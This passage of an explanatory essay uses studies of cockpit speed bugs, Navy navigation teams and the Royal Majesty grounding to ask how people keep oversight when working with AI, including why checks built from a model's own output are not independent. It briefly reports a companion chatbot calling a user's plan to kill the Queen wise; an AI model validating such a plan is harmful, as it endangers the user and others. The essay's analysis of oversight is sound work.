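# Where understanding and control reside when people and AI think together

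## What does it mean for people and tools to think as one system?

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies thinking as a process spread across people, tools and records. Most psychologists try to explain the behaviour of individuals, but researchers in distributed cognition try to explain the behaviour of a whole working system, such as a crew together with its instruments. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, did much to establish the approach in the 1990s with studies of navigation teams on ship bridges and pilots in airline cockpits.

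This approach is now relevant to a newer problem, which is that when a person writes, programs or does research in close collaboration with an AI system, it can be unclear afterwards who understood the problem and who decided the outcome. Some proposals for keeping humans in control of AI rely on this kind of collaboration, so it matters a lot where in it understanding and control reside. A cockpit is an easier place to start, because almost everything there that carries information is visible and an observer can follow a number from one place to the next.

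In this literature, a *representation* is anything that carries information for a task, such as a dial position, a spoken number, a chart mark or a memory. *Cognition, Distributed*, a short overview of the field, counts memory, decision making, inference and learning as cognitive processes, and describes them all as the propagation and transformation of representations. Mainstream cognitive scientists would agree with that description. Distributed cognition starts from the fact that it doesn't require the representations to be inside anyone's head.

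### Landing speeds on an MD-80

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins followed one small task through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner.

An airliner's wing is suited to fast flight. Below a certain speed it produces too little lift and the aircraft stalls, which is very dangerous near the ground. To fly slowly, the crew extends slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back edge in steps, and each step lowers the speed at which the wing stalls. Each wing setting therefore has its own minimum safe speed. Extending the flaps and slats at higher speeds strains them, so the crew waits until the aircraft has slowed nearly to the minimum for its current setting before making the next change. The crew has to make several of these changes in a row, each within a fairly narrow range of speeds that depends on the aircraft's weight that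 day.

Two pilots share the work. One flies, and the other handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still time to spare, the pilot who is not flying looks at the fuel panel, where a display gives the aircraft's gross weight. In Hutchins's example it shows 121,600 pounds. The cockpit also has a booklet of cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds of weight, and the pilot opens it at the card for 122,000 pounds. These are the speeds on the card, with a note of which ones the crew will later mark on the airspeed dials:

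| Flaps (degrees) | Slats | Speed on the card (knots) | Marker on the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | 227, minimum | yes |
| 0 | out | 177, minimum | yes |
| 11 | out | 155, minimum | no |
| 15 | out | 152, minimum | yes |
| 28 | out | 142, minimum | no |
| 40 | out | 137, minimum | no |
| 28 | out | 132, landing | no |
| 40 | out | 128, landing | yes |

The pilot found the speeds by matching one number to another, without anyone doing arithmetic. The weight and its speeds are on the same card, so finding the right weight also gives the right speeds. Hutchins would still call this a computation, which he defines, according to *Some simple definitions in Distributed Cognition (DCog)*, as "the propagation of representational state across representational media". The pilot then leaves the booklet open where both crew members can see it, so it shows the speeds and also records the crew's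 earlier decision about the weight.

Next, the pilot who is not flying reads the speeds aloud and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot sets four speed bugs, small pointers that slide around the rim of the airspeed dial, to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. The speeds are now on a card and on two dials. They also existed briefly as speech, and both pilots may remember them, though nobody can say how firmly.

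Ten or fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow, and the needle on each dial falls towards the marker at 227. As it gets close, the pilot flying calls "Flaps 0", which in this procedure means slats out and flaps still in. The other pilot checks that the speed is right for the change and moves a handle to the matching label, and the slats extend. The needle continues towards 177, and the crew repeats the exchange for the next setting.

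### What the markers change

Without markers, the pilot flying would have to remember 227, read the number at the needle, compare the two, and recall which wing setting goes with the result. With markers, the pilot looks to see whether the needle is near a marker. This replaces remembering and comparing numbers with judging nearness, which people do quickly even when they are busy.

The markers also divide the dial into regions. Between 227 and 177 the wing needs slats, below 177 it needs flaps at 11 or 15 degrees, below 152 it needs 28 or 40, and speeds below 128 are dangerous. The dial doesn't show what each region means. Pilots learn this in training and see it when they look at the dial, so the system still depends on knowledge in their heads, though they don't have to remember the numbers.

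On the final approach to the runway, the crew uses another marker inside the instrument, an orange one called the salmon bug, to show the target speed. The pilot who is not flying must speak up whenever the speed is more than five knots from the target. The marker's base covers about ten knots of the scale, five on either side of the target, so the pilot can check the speed by seeing whether the needle points at the marker, without subtracting. If necessary, the pilot calls out something like "five knots fast". The call turns a visual reading into sound, which helps a colleague who is looking at other things.

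In the ten-knot trick, pilots use the width of the marker's base in a way that its designers had not thought of. An engineer who had written specifications for the airspeed indicator of the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specifications don't set this width. On the drawings, the base just fits between the large ten-knot ticks, so that pilots can find the marker easily and it never hides more than one tick.

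Donald Norman, Hutchins's colleague and mentor, shows the same effect with a game in *Things that make us smart*, where he uses it to explain the power of representations. Two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Suppose the first player has 8, 4 and 5, and the second has 2 and 3 and must move. It takes a while to see that the second player must pick 6, because 4, 5 and 6 make 15. If the digits are arranged in a square with the rows 4 3 8, 9 5 1 and 2 7 6, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and the game becomes tic-tac-toe. The first player is now one step from completing a diagonal, and it is easy to see where to block. The second player finds the move faster without having learned any more arithmetic.

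People in aviation commonly describe the markers as a memory aid. Hutchins thinks this misdescribes them: "Speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds". In his account, the markers change the system that does the remembering and leave the pilot's own memory as it was. He means "remembering" fairly literally, and the process fits any ordinary description of what memory is for. The crew creates a representation inside the cockpit, much of it on the rim of a dial. The cockpit holds it for a quarter of an hour, and the crew then uses it to organize what it does.

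Hutchins (1999), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, extends the argument to tools in general. A *cognitive artifact* is a made thing that helps carry out a mental task, such as a chart, a checklist or a language model (the kind of text-producing program behind chatbots). Following the psychologists Michael Cole and Peg Griffin, Hutchins says that someone who writes a shopping list and reads it in the shop is using a different set of skills, reading and writing, to do a memory task, even though the person seems to have a better memory. The boundaries of the category are unclear. Giardino (2025), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, recounts that Norman introduced the term in the 1990s for devices designed to hold, display or work on information, while Hutchins also considered things nobody designed, such as the night sky, which Micronesian navigators use as a 32-point compass. Norman's narrower definition is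 enough for discussing AI.

Hutchins based his account, which he calls "somewhat stylized", on an airline's operations manual, more than 100 flights as an observer and recordings of crews in simulators. This is strong evidence for the part of the process outside the pilots' heads, since anyone in the cockpit can see the card and the dials. It is much weaker evidence that the pilots' own memory stays as it was. Hutchins suspects that pilots do remember the speeds to some extent in the ordinary way, and grants that saying, hearing and setting the numbers gives them plenty of chances to learn them. He did not test whether they could recall the speeds with the dials covered during an approach. The conclusion is therefore best taken as a claim about explanation. An account of the landing doesn't need to credit the pilots with a better memory, because the markers would work whether or not the pilots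 could recite the speeds.

How well a person performs with a tool is therefore weak evidence of what the person knows. A captain might be able to recite every speed for 122,000 pounds, while a new first officer has forgotten them all by the time the markers are set. Given the card and the dials, they may fly identical approaches, and someone with only the flight records could not tell which pilot flew which. Worse performance without a tool also doesn't show that a person knows less. Removing the markers makes the approach harder, but it doesn't make anyone's memory worse. Finding out what a person knows requires examining the person, even when the system performs well.

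### Control, understanding and related terms

The cockpit supplies cases for several words that people use loosely when they talk about working with AI.

*Coupling* is continuous two-way influence between a person and a tool, so that each one's next step depends on the other's last. A pilot is coupled to the throttles and airspeed dial when the pilot adds thrust, sees the needle move, and eases off in response. The pilots are hardly coupled to the speed card, because it affects what they do but nothing they do affects it. Evidently, a tool can be essential to a system even when it is barely coupled to the people who use it.

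*Augmentation* is using a tool to extend what a person can think or do while the person keeps directing the work. *Delegation* is handing a task to a tool and receiving the result. The orange marker serves both, and the dial looks the same in either case. A pilot who works the throttles by hand to keep the needle on the marker is using it for augmentation. The marker also shows the speed the crew has set for the autothrottle, a device that adjusts thrust automatically. A crew that lets the autothrottle hold that speed has delegated the job.

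Some definitions of delegation, such as the one in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. The simpler sense, handing over a task, is more useful here because it leaves open whether authority has moved too. People often hand over a task without having decided that, or without having thought about it.

*Control* is the power to make the outcome follow one's own aims, including the power to notice and stop a wrong course. *Judgment* is deciding what to aim for and whether a result is good enough, for reasons one could give. An MD-80 crew exercises judgment when it chooses whether to land with flaps at 28 or 40 degrees. But whoever drew up the tables that give the crew its landing speed exercised much of the judgment behind that speed long before the flight. They had to balance a fast landing, which gives the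 pilot better control in the air and a larger margin above the stall, against a slow one, which needs less runway and does less damage if something goes wrong.

*Understanding* is a grasp of why something holds. A person shows it by explaining the thing, applying it to new cases and saying what would change it. Explanation alone would be too easy a test, at least for machines. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a narrow case study in which six language models tried to tell which text a teenager had written. The model that was least accurate and most confident when it judged the texts blind also gave an extensive and specific diagnosis of its own errors. A single odd task can't establish much about language models in general, but this one clearly shows that a model can explain fluently without the competence its explanation would suggest.

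Control and understanding are different things, though people who are good at their jobs usually have both. A pilot can control an aircraft's speed without understanding it, holding it within five knots of the target all the way down even if they can't explain why 122,000 pounds calls for 128 knots and not 120. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives an example of understanding without control, a critic in a research project who spots a problem but has no authority to stop the work. The same paper cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. If Shneiderman is right, measuring how much of the work the machine does won't show who is in control.

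Control still depends partly on understanding, however, because it includes noticing a wrong course, and people notice more when they understand more. The orange marker shows when the speed is off target, but not when the target itself is wrong. Suppose the crew opened the booklet at the card for a much lighter aircraft. Every marker on both dials would be in the wrong place, and the needle could still follow them perfectly. To catch the mistake, somebody would have to know that the speeds depend on weight and compare the weight on the card with the weight on the fuel panel. Airline cross-checks give crews an occasion to make that comparison. A person with very little understanding can therefore keep a process on the course that the instruments set. Recognizing that the course is wrong takes more understanding, and this is the kind of control that people worry about losing to AI.

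### Where the system ends

If thinking runs across people and tools, we need a way to decide which tools belong to the system. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) proposed that the boundary of a cognitive process depends on how its elements function together, not on where they are. The speed card is part of the process of remembering the landing speeds because the pilots use it to remember them, while a novel in the captain's bag is not, even if it is closer to the captain's head. Hollan and colleagues also deny that a process is cognitive merely because it happens in a brain.

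They distinguish three kinds of distribution: across the members of a group, between what is inside people and what is outside them, and through time, as when the products of earlier work change later work. All three occur on the MD-80. The delay also helps the crew, which finds the speeds when it has little to do and uses them when it is busy.

It can be hard to see everything a tool does until someone removes it. Hollan and colleagues describe how the major aircraft makers replaced the round airspeed dial with digital displays, which pilots call speed tapes. The tapes performed the official function of an airspeed indicator by showing the airspeed, but pilots rarely think of speed as a number. They use the layout of the dial to see how their present speed relates to the speeds they want, and the tapes lacked the features they relied on for this. Boeing's 737-700 later came with a copy of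 the old mechanical dial, drawn on a screen. Hollan and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of any method for finding out how pilots had been using the dial, and suspect that a designer who had known could have built the same support into a tape. Anyone who automates a task based on its official description risks a similar loss.

Applied to AI, the principle means that a language model in a distant data centre can be as much a part of someone's thinking as the notepad on their desk. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) applies a similar idea to long-running work with AI, focusing on how the components depend on one another, whereas most research measures each component separately. The principle also means that a "pair" of one person and one AI is usually a simplification. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) criticizes the standard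 models of human-automation interaction for assuming a single human with a single machine, when emergency services and armed forces rely on many teams and artifacts. *Channels and Substrates* (2026) objects to treating AI as an independent agent added to a workflow, and favours spreading computational help through the instruments and surroundings that people already use.

There is a limit to what the principle can do. It tells a researcher what to include when explaining a result. It doesn't tell anyone which part of the system understood the result, or who could have stopped it. Licensed pilots and printed cards both belong to the cockpit system, and that doesn't make them alike. (Some philosophers go further and argue that a tool can be part of a person's own mind, the extended mind thesis, but the cockpit analysis works whether or not they are right.)

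### From a speed card to a language model

Hutchins identified computers as a special case in his 1999 encyclopedia entry. He noted in passing that they reorganize human skills, as every cognitive artifact does, but may also mimic certain aspects of human cognitive function. With language models, this mimicry has become the main difficulty in applying his analysis of the cockpit to AI.

A speed card lists eight speeds, fixed before the flight and the same for every crew at that weight. A language model composes an answer that may never have existed before, and that answer already contains many choices about what to mention, what to leave out and what to conclude. If a person had made those choices, they would count as judgment. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition*, coined the word "midtended" for this kind of work. They place it between intended creation,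 which a person directs from within, and the familiar case in which an outside process extends what the person does. It is easy to separate what a speed card supplies from what the crew decides, but it may be impossible to separate what the model supplied from what the person decided in a paragraph they have revised together six times.

A model also adapts to its user, whereas the 227 on a speed card stays the same whatever its reader wants. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) gives the example of chatbots with memory features, which tailor their answers to earlier conversations. What the user said last week affects the model's answer today, which affects what the user says next. This mutual influence is coupling in the full sense, and it can be close. Osler argues that a tool becomes more integrated into someone's thinking with increases in factors such as how much information flows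 between them, how much the person trusts the tool, and how personal it has become. A chatbot in daily use can rate highly on all of these, whereas a speed card is trusted a great deal but is not personal at all.

Osler also argues that people respond to a chatbot partly as they would to another person, so its agreement can feel like confirmation. She examines the extreme case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in December 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks, a companion chatbot had called his plan wise and assured him that he was well trained. Chail was suffering from psychosis, and a companion app from 2021 is a poor guide to the models of 2026, so the case doesn't show how common such things are. It does show that a chatbot, unlike a printed card, can return a user's own error in a form that looks like a second opinion.

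A language model can also be wrong without visible signs. A wrong speed card can look as convincing as a right one, but it lists the weight next to the speeds, so a pilot can quickly see whether it fits the aircraft, and a misprint would be the same on every flight until someone found it. A language model's answers may come with no comparable check. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) examines 3,019 short answers given with high stated confidence by the small model that Apple makes available to developers on its devices. Of these, 2,161 were wrong. A classifier given 15 features that a user could see, such as length, hedging and the stated confidence, could barely separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Its AUROC score was 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

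Apple's model has about three billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and larger models make far fewer mistakes on such questions. But a model can make fewer mistakes without those mistakes being easier to spot. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 456 questions that depended on a word's meaning in one particular setting, without giving it the definition. The model's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of only 0.62.

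Pandey and colleagues did find that it helped to put each question to the model several times and distrust the answer when the replies disagreed. With five replies, the score rose to 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematical word problems. On the DeepSeek questions, it was only 0.62 even with ten replies, no better than with stated confidence. This is probably because a model without the definition can make the same mistake every time, and asking again adds no new information. The pilot with the wrong card has an independent check, because the weight on the fuel panel doesn't come from the booklet.

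## How do crews catch mistakes, and how does automation weaken the catching?

Pilots can check the speed card against the weight on the fuel panel, which does not share the card's source of error. Ship navigators rely on the same kind of check because navigation teams make a lot of mistakes.

In the 1980s, Hutchins and the psychologist Colleen Seifert observed navigation teams on several large Navy ships during real operations, taking notes and recording audio and video. Every team did its job satisfactorily, but Seifert and Hutchins found "surprisingly high rates of error," as they report in *Learning from Error*. The teams caught and corrected virtually all of these errors themselves, so the final positions showed little sign of them.

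It is hard to establish that the team caught "virtually all" errors, because observers can count an uncaught error only if they notice it. The tally would miss any misreading that looked plausible to both the whole team and the researchers replaying the tape. Hutchins's many years of experience in ocean navigation reduce this risk, but the safest conclusion is still that a team can produce reliable positions even when its members are individually unreliable.

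Seifert and Hutchins attribute the errors more to learning on the job than to tiredness or carelessness. A Navy team has to work out the ship's position and also train its own future members, because experienced people keep leaving and novices replace them. Schools can teach the individual skills, but people generally have to learn to work together on the job, and they make mistakes while learning.

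### Three lines on a chart

When a ship enters or leaves port, navigating can be too much work for one person, so a team does it. Two bearing observers, one on each side of the ship, point telescopic sights at landmarks and read each landmark's direction, or bearing, from a scale. The scale is connected to the gyrocompass, which finds north with a spinning wheel instead of a magnet. The observers report each bearing as three digits. On the bridge, a recorder logs the numbers, and a plotter draws a pencil line on the chart through each landmark in the reported direction. The ship must be somewhere on that line. The team usually repeats this cycle every three minutes.

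Two bearing lines are enough to give a ship's position, which is where they cross. But any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, so the crossing doesn't show whether one of them is badly wrong. Navigators therefore plot a third line. Three good lines nearly meet at a point and form a tiny triangle, and if one of them is wrong the triangle grows. For example, misreading the bearing of a landmark two nautical miles away by ten degrees shifts its line by about 650 metres. Hutchins writes in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that the navigator's anxiety is generally proportional to the size of the triangle.

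The triangle compares three sightings, but it may not reveal a compass error because all three depend on the same compass. If the compass is off, every line is wrong by the same angle. With most arrangements of landmarks, the triangle still grows, which warns the plotter. But if the ship and the three landmarks lie on a single circle, the lines meet exactly at one point in the wrong place, and the plotter gets no warning.

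### What it takes to notice an error

Seifert and Hutchins list four conditions for detecting an error:

- **Access:** the person can see or hear the error, or some sign of it.
- **Knowledge or expectation:** the person knows the process, or has some idea of what the result should be, so that the error looks wrong.
- **Attention:** the person is actually monitoring the work.
- **Perspective:** the person looks at the work in a way that brings out this kind of error, since people who use a number for different purposes notice different things about it.

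Team members on a ship's bridge can easily follow each other's work because so much of it happens aloud or in plain view. They catch many errors by watching and listening to those around them, and each seems to feel responsible for every part of the job they could help with. But their attention is limited, and when the work gets heavy, they make more errors and have less time to watch for each other's.

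The teams get much of their knowledge from the way sailors are promoted. Novices start with the simplest jobs, gathering data, and move up to jobs that process it, so they advance through the team in the same direction as the information. A plotter who receives an odd bearing has already worked as a bearing observer and knows how people misread the scale. Seifert and Hutchins point out that this arrangement isn't necessary and that apparently nobody intended it. A navy that recruited plotters straight from a classroom could lose the benefit without ever having known about it.

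Experience also helps people work out why an error happened. In one of Seifert and Hutchins's examples, a ship is directly west of the harbour at noon, and a novice must say how much farther west it can go and still be back at 1600. The novice marks off four hours' travel from the harbour entrance. If the ship is 10 miles out and makes 10 knots, the mark is 40 miles from the harbour, and the ship would reach it at 1500, still four hours from home. The right method is to subtract the one hour needed to return from the present position and spend half of the remaining three hours going west. The ship then turns round at 1330, 25 miles out, and is back at 1600. A more experienced quartermaster sees the novice's mark and objects that a ship due back at 1600 would not keep going west until it got there. Seifert and Hutchins think that someone with this experience can recognise which familiar problem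 the novice has solved by mistake, and fit the explanation to it.

The plotter can catch errors that the bearing observers miss because they see bearings differently. To an observer, a bearing may be only three digits on a scale. The plotter has to treat it as a direction across the chart, where a wrong one can look absurd. Seifert and Hutchins describe the observers as taking the perspective of "meter readers", who often pass on errors they could have recognised by thinking about which way they were looking. The observers know what the numbers are for, but their job gives them little reason to think about it. The proposed remedy is to show them the full circle of directions on the gyrocompass, instead of the small part visible at one time.

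Some ships also have an *evaluator*, a qualified navigator who watches the team and judges its work without doing the calculations. The evaluator pays attention to how well the calculated position fits the physical world, which the others may be too busy to do. In this arrangement the team is, as Seifert and Hutchins put it, "wasting" someone who knows how to do the job. If the evaluator joined in, the team might make fewer errors but would probably catch fewer of those it made.

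A ship can also have a second team work out the position from different data. A commenter in *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a thread on the gCaptain sailors' forum, saw team navigation on US Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987. The commenter recalls that while the bridge team worked, a team in the combat information centre plotted the position by radar, for comparison and as a backup in poor visibility. Radar errors and misread telescopic sights have little in common, so agreement between the teams is good evidence that the position is right.

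Even when a crew detects an error, somebody has to act on it. Maritime Reporter (2005) describes a ship whose commanding officer deferred to a harbour pilot. The navigation team's plot showed the ship outside the channel, and both that team and the combat information centre team gave warnings. The pilot, who investigators later found was fatigued, disagreed and did not follow their recommendations until it was too late. The teams met all four conditions for detecting the error but did not control the ship.

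### When the compass failed

Hutchins was aboard a Navy ship he calls the *Palau* when an engineering breakdown disabled its gyrocompass as it entered a harbour. The team could no longer read true bearings directly and had to calculate each one by adding four numbers: the magnetic compass heading, the deviation (a correction for the ship's own magnetism), the variation (a correction for the difference between magnetic and true north), and the landmark's direction relative to the bow. For example, with a compass heading of 40 degrees, a deviation of 3, a variation of 14 and a landmark 63 degrees to the right of the bow, the true bearing is 120 degrees.

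The team left out deviation, and tried various ways of doing the sum over 38 lines of position before anyone discovered the missing term. In the example above, every bearing would have come out as 117. The triangles were too large, so the crew knew that something was wrong, but not what. Hutchins describes from the video how the plotter moved the plotting tool over the chart, trying small changes to each line that would shrink the triangle. Each time, the line had to turn slightly clockwise, which means a larger number on the tool's scale. All three bearings needed a small addition, as one would expect if a term were missing from the sum. Hutchins acknowledges that he could not see the plotter draw that conclusion.

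The team also had to find a new way to divide the work. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) reports that, after a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a stable arrangement much like one a good designer might have produced. Team members worked out parts of the solution consciously, but the division of mental labour mostly arose as each person adapted to what the immediate task seemed to require, and these adaptations fitted together. Hutchins concludes that the organisation found the solution before any of its members did.

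"Discovered" is a strong word for an arrangement that nobody had yet noticed, but the observation is important because it means a group can regain control of its work before any member understands how the group is now working. Such adaptation has limits, though. The crew could not get accurate positions from any division of labour that left out deviation, and it took a person who knew about deviation to recognise what the triangles meant.

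### The *Royal Majesty*

The *Palau*'s crew knew immediately that it had a problem, but on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, an equipment failure went unnoticed for about 34 hours. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reconstructs the voyage from the crew's point of view.

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. Shortly before one o'clock, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose and the receiver lost the satellite signal. The receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from an earlier one, the compass heading and the speed. Such an estimate can miss sideways drift from wind and current. An easterly wind and the current it caused then carried the ship 17 nautical miles off course, at an average of only about half a knot.

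The receiver did give a warning. During the busy first hour of the voyage, it sounded an alarm like a digital wristwatch's for less than a second. After that it showed the codes DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, which meant it could not calculate a satellite position. The letters were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, on a 7.5 by 9 centimetre screen that stood on a chart table behind a curtain at the back of the bridge.

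The bridge also had a safeguard against bad GPS data. The autopilot estimated the ship's position from the compass and speed log, and would sound an alarm at the forward console if its estimate differed from the GPS position. But it regularly reset its estimate to the GPS position. The receiver and the autopilot came from different manufacturers that used different versions of the communication standard, and the receiver sent its own estimates with the same label as real satellite positions. The autopilot was therefore comparing two estimates that were made from the same kinds of data and started from the same place. They agreed until the ship grounded, so the alarm never sounded.

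The officers had several other chances to find the error. Most of these checks depended on the GPS receiver too, in one way or another:

| Check | Source of the information | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's estimate against GPS | Compass and log, regularly reset to GPS | They agreed |
| Radar map against paper chart | GPS for both | They agreed |
| First buoy against radar map | Real radar echo, on a map positioned by GPS | The officer took another buoy for the expected one |
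| Master's visits to the bridge | Mainly the same map and chart | The master made no correction |
| Loran-C receiver | Separate radio navigation system | Officers looked at the figures but did not plot them |
| Lookouts | Their own eyes | The second officer did not act on their reports |

On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy called BA at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The radar showed an echo exactly where the map placed BA, but it came from a different buoy, AR, about 15 miles to the west-south-west of BA. Glare on the water prevented anyone from identifying the buoy by sight. The echo itself didn't depend on GPS, but the officer used a map positioned by GPS to identify it, so it no longer served as independent evidence.

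At 22:25 the ship ran aground east of Nantucket. None of the more than 1,000 passengers were injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost the company $7 million.

In terms of the four conditions, the officers had *access* to the error throughout the voyage, but not from where they mostly worked. The integrated bridge had moved navigation from the chart table to the forward console, which didn't show that the GPS receiver was estimating the ship's position. A separate Loran-C position was available beside the GPS receiver, but someone had to plot it to see what it meant.

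Their *knowledge* was uneven. They knew what DR meant, because the ship's structure had occasionally blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes, and each time the map on the radar screen had jumped about. Then in February somebody moved the antenna, and the jumping largely stopped. The officers had come to treat a steady map as an accurate one, and after the cable came loose the map was perfectly steady. It was their first ship with an integrated bridge, and the owners had not bought the manufacturer's classroom and simulator training. No officer had ever done the earlier step by hand, as a Navy plotter checking a bearing has, because it was now a data exchange between two machines.

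Lützhöft and Dekker accept that the officers paid less attention to the equipment because it had worked well for so long. But the officers still went to the chart table, looked at the GPS display and carefully copied its position onto the chart. They saw a position, as they expected to, and much like the bearing observers, they read the figures without asking how the instrument had produced them.

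*Perspective* failed most completely, because the officers, the master, the autopilot and the radar map all relied on one receiver for the ship's position. The master was well placed to act as evaluator, since he had the authority and experience and was free of the routine work. On several visits he spent some minutes checking the position and corrected nothing, which the officers may have taken as confirmation. Someone who evaluates a team by reading its instruments can tell whether the team is following them correctly, but not whether they are accurate.

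Some people had evidence of the ship's position that didn't come from this system. The lookouts reported red lights and, about five minutes before the grounding, blue and white water. Around an hour and a half earlier, two Portuguese fishing vessels had tried to warn the ship by radio, but they called it only "cruise boat", then spoke to each other in Portuguese. A later call gave the ship's actual position, but an officer who trusted the radar map would have thought it was another ship's.

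### Careless officers or a hidden fault?

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated the grounding, largely blamed the officers. It found that "despite repeated indications" they had missed numerous opportunities to detect that the ship was off track. The Board listed at least five things the second officer should have done near the end but did not. It also cited research showing that people are poor monitors of automated systems, and accepted that the officers probably did not know the alarm's limits.

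Lützhöft and Dekker think the Board's conclusion ignores its own research. They distinguish *available* data, which an investigator can later show were there, from *observable* data, whose significance someone doing the job could have worked out at the time. The letters DR were available for 34 hours. To use them, an officer would have had to leave the console, look for something other than a position, and work out what the letters implied for the autopilot. Lützhöft and Dekker judge a display by whether it helps people see what they did not expect. The two letters on the GPS display fail that test, while a growing triangle passes it because the plotter cannot plot the position without producing the triangle.

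The ship's rules might have filled the gap, but they were inconsistent. The international training convention and the autopilot manual called for officers to cross-check the ship's position, while the captain's own bridge procedures and a company circular on officers' duties did not mention it.

Lützhöft and Dekker have the better explanation for most of the voyage. The master and several officers, all professionals who were rested and apparently sober, missed the same fault over successive watches. Carelessness might explain one officer missing it, but the bridge is the more likely cause when everyone there does. Telling them to be more careful would also have done little, because they believed they were already checking.

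Lützhöft and Dekker's account is less convincing for the last three hours. They write that the crew overlooked all the warnings because "there were no warnings", but a lookout shouted about white water, which is harder to miss than a two-letter code behind a curtain. The second officer also failed to see the next buoy, yet told the master that it had been sighted. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that he may have meant only that the ship had passed the place where the buoy should have been. That may be so, but his report kept the master from learning the one fact that might have made him suspicious, and a common bridge rule is to call the master when something expected does not happen. Much of what they say about the officer's thinking, including a possible cultural or hierarchical distance from the lookouts, is conjecture.

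The two readings also answer different questions, so both can be right. The Board asked what the officers could have done to prevent the accident, and Lützhöft and Dekker asked why the officers' actions made sense to them. Automation had made the error hard to notice early on. By the time strong evidence arrived, the officers had seen their instruments agree for more than a day, so they explained each anomaly away as a fault in the radar or a call meant for another ship.

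### The arithmetic of shared error

Another check based on GPS would not have saved the *Royal Majesty*, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, the chance is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the chance of a double miss for unrelated checks, and the second is the covariance, the extra amount that comes from their tendency to miss the same things. With p at 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

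| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Errors that both checks miss | Errors left out of 1,000 | Of the errors one check misses, share the other also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second check still looks good when tested alone, because it catches 90% of all errors. But it catches fewer than half of the errors that get past the first check, which are the ones it is there to catch. Independence can therefore matter more than accuracy. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors let through only 1% if they are unrelated, while two that each miss 5% let through about 2.6% if their correlation is 0.5.

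Two checks can be perfectly correlated even if they never influence each other. If one error in ten is of a kind that neither can detect, and both detect all the rest, they miss the same 10% and ρ is 1. The correlation therefore depends on the kinds of error that occur as well as on the checks. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* had gone off during earlier brief signal losses, when the GPS position jumped. It could not detect a smooth change to estimated positions, and the officers could not have learned this from its earlier successes.

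The correlation can also be slightly negative, if each check tends to catch what the other misses. If each check misses 10% of errors, a correlation of −1/9 means that no error gets past both. Two people with different perspectives, such as a plotter who thinks about directions and an observer who concentrates on digits, can therefore catch more errors together than two people who work separately but look for the same things.

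### Checking an AI with material from the AI

Suppose a person and a language model both look for errors in a manual that contains 1,000 of them, and each would miss 100 if working alone. If the person reads the whole manual without seeing the model's findings, and the errors each misses are unrelated, about 10 errors remain. If the person only checks the model's list, they can remove false alarms, but all 100 errors that the model missed remain. In both cases an organisation could truthfully say that a human had reviewed the manual.

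The same problem arises when the model has written the thing that needs checking. A person might ask for a summary of a long report, with supporting quotations, and compare the two. This will expose any contradiction between them, but not the omission of a paragraph that changes the meaning, because the model chose the quotations too. Likewise, a model that misunderstands what a program is meant to do can build the same misunderstanding into the program and its tests, so the program passes. As with the radar map and the paper chart, agreement between such materials shows that they are consistent and may show little more.

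Material from the model can still support an independent check if it leads the person to something the model did not produce. A page reference, for example, lets the person open the report and read the text around the quotation. But the person may read that text with the model's summary in mind and see what the summary led them to expect, just as the chief officer expected the BA buoy and believed he had seen it.

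The autopilot's backup is perhaps the closest parallel to a person working with an AI. It calculated its own position but regularly reset it to the GPS figure, so each comparison started from the figure it was supposed to test. A person has the advantage of knowledge that did not come from the model. But someone who reads the model's answer before forming a view, then revises that view after each of its explanations, may end up starting every check from the model's position. Experiments are needed to show how far this happens in practice. If it does happen, expertise alone won't make the person an independent check, and writing down an answer, or at least an expectation, before looking at the model's will help.

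Independent checks take time. A person who redoes all of the model's work from the original sources saves no time by using it, just as a crew that appoints an evaluator has one fewer capable navigator. A three-line position avoids most of this extra work because one more bearing is quick to take and any disagreement appears on the chart without anyone having to look for it. For work with AI, the equivalent might be to check a few randomly chosen claims against the original documents, or to test a program on a case whose answer the person already knows. On the *Royal Majesty*, the Loran-C receiver could have provided such a check. Its position was already displayed beside the GPS receiver, and plotting both positions on the chart would have shown that they were miles apart.

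## What do augmentation proposals say keeps people in control?

A navigation team keeps control of a ship by catching errors. The first proposals for using computers to extend human thought describe a simpler kind of control, in which the person sets the goals and judges the results, and the machine does the work in between.

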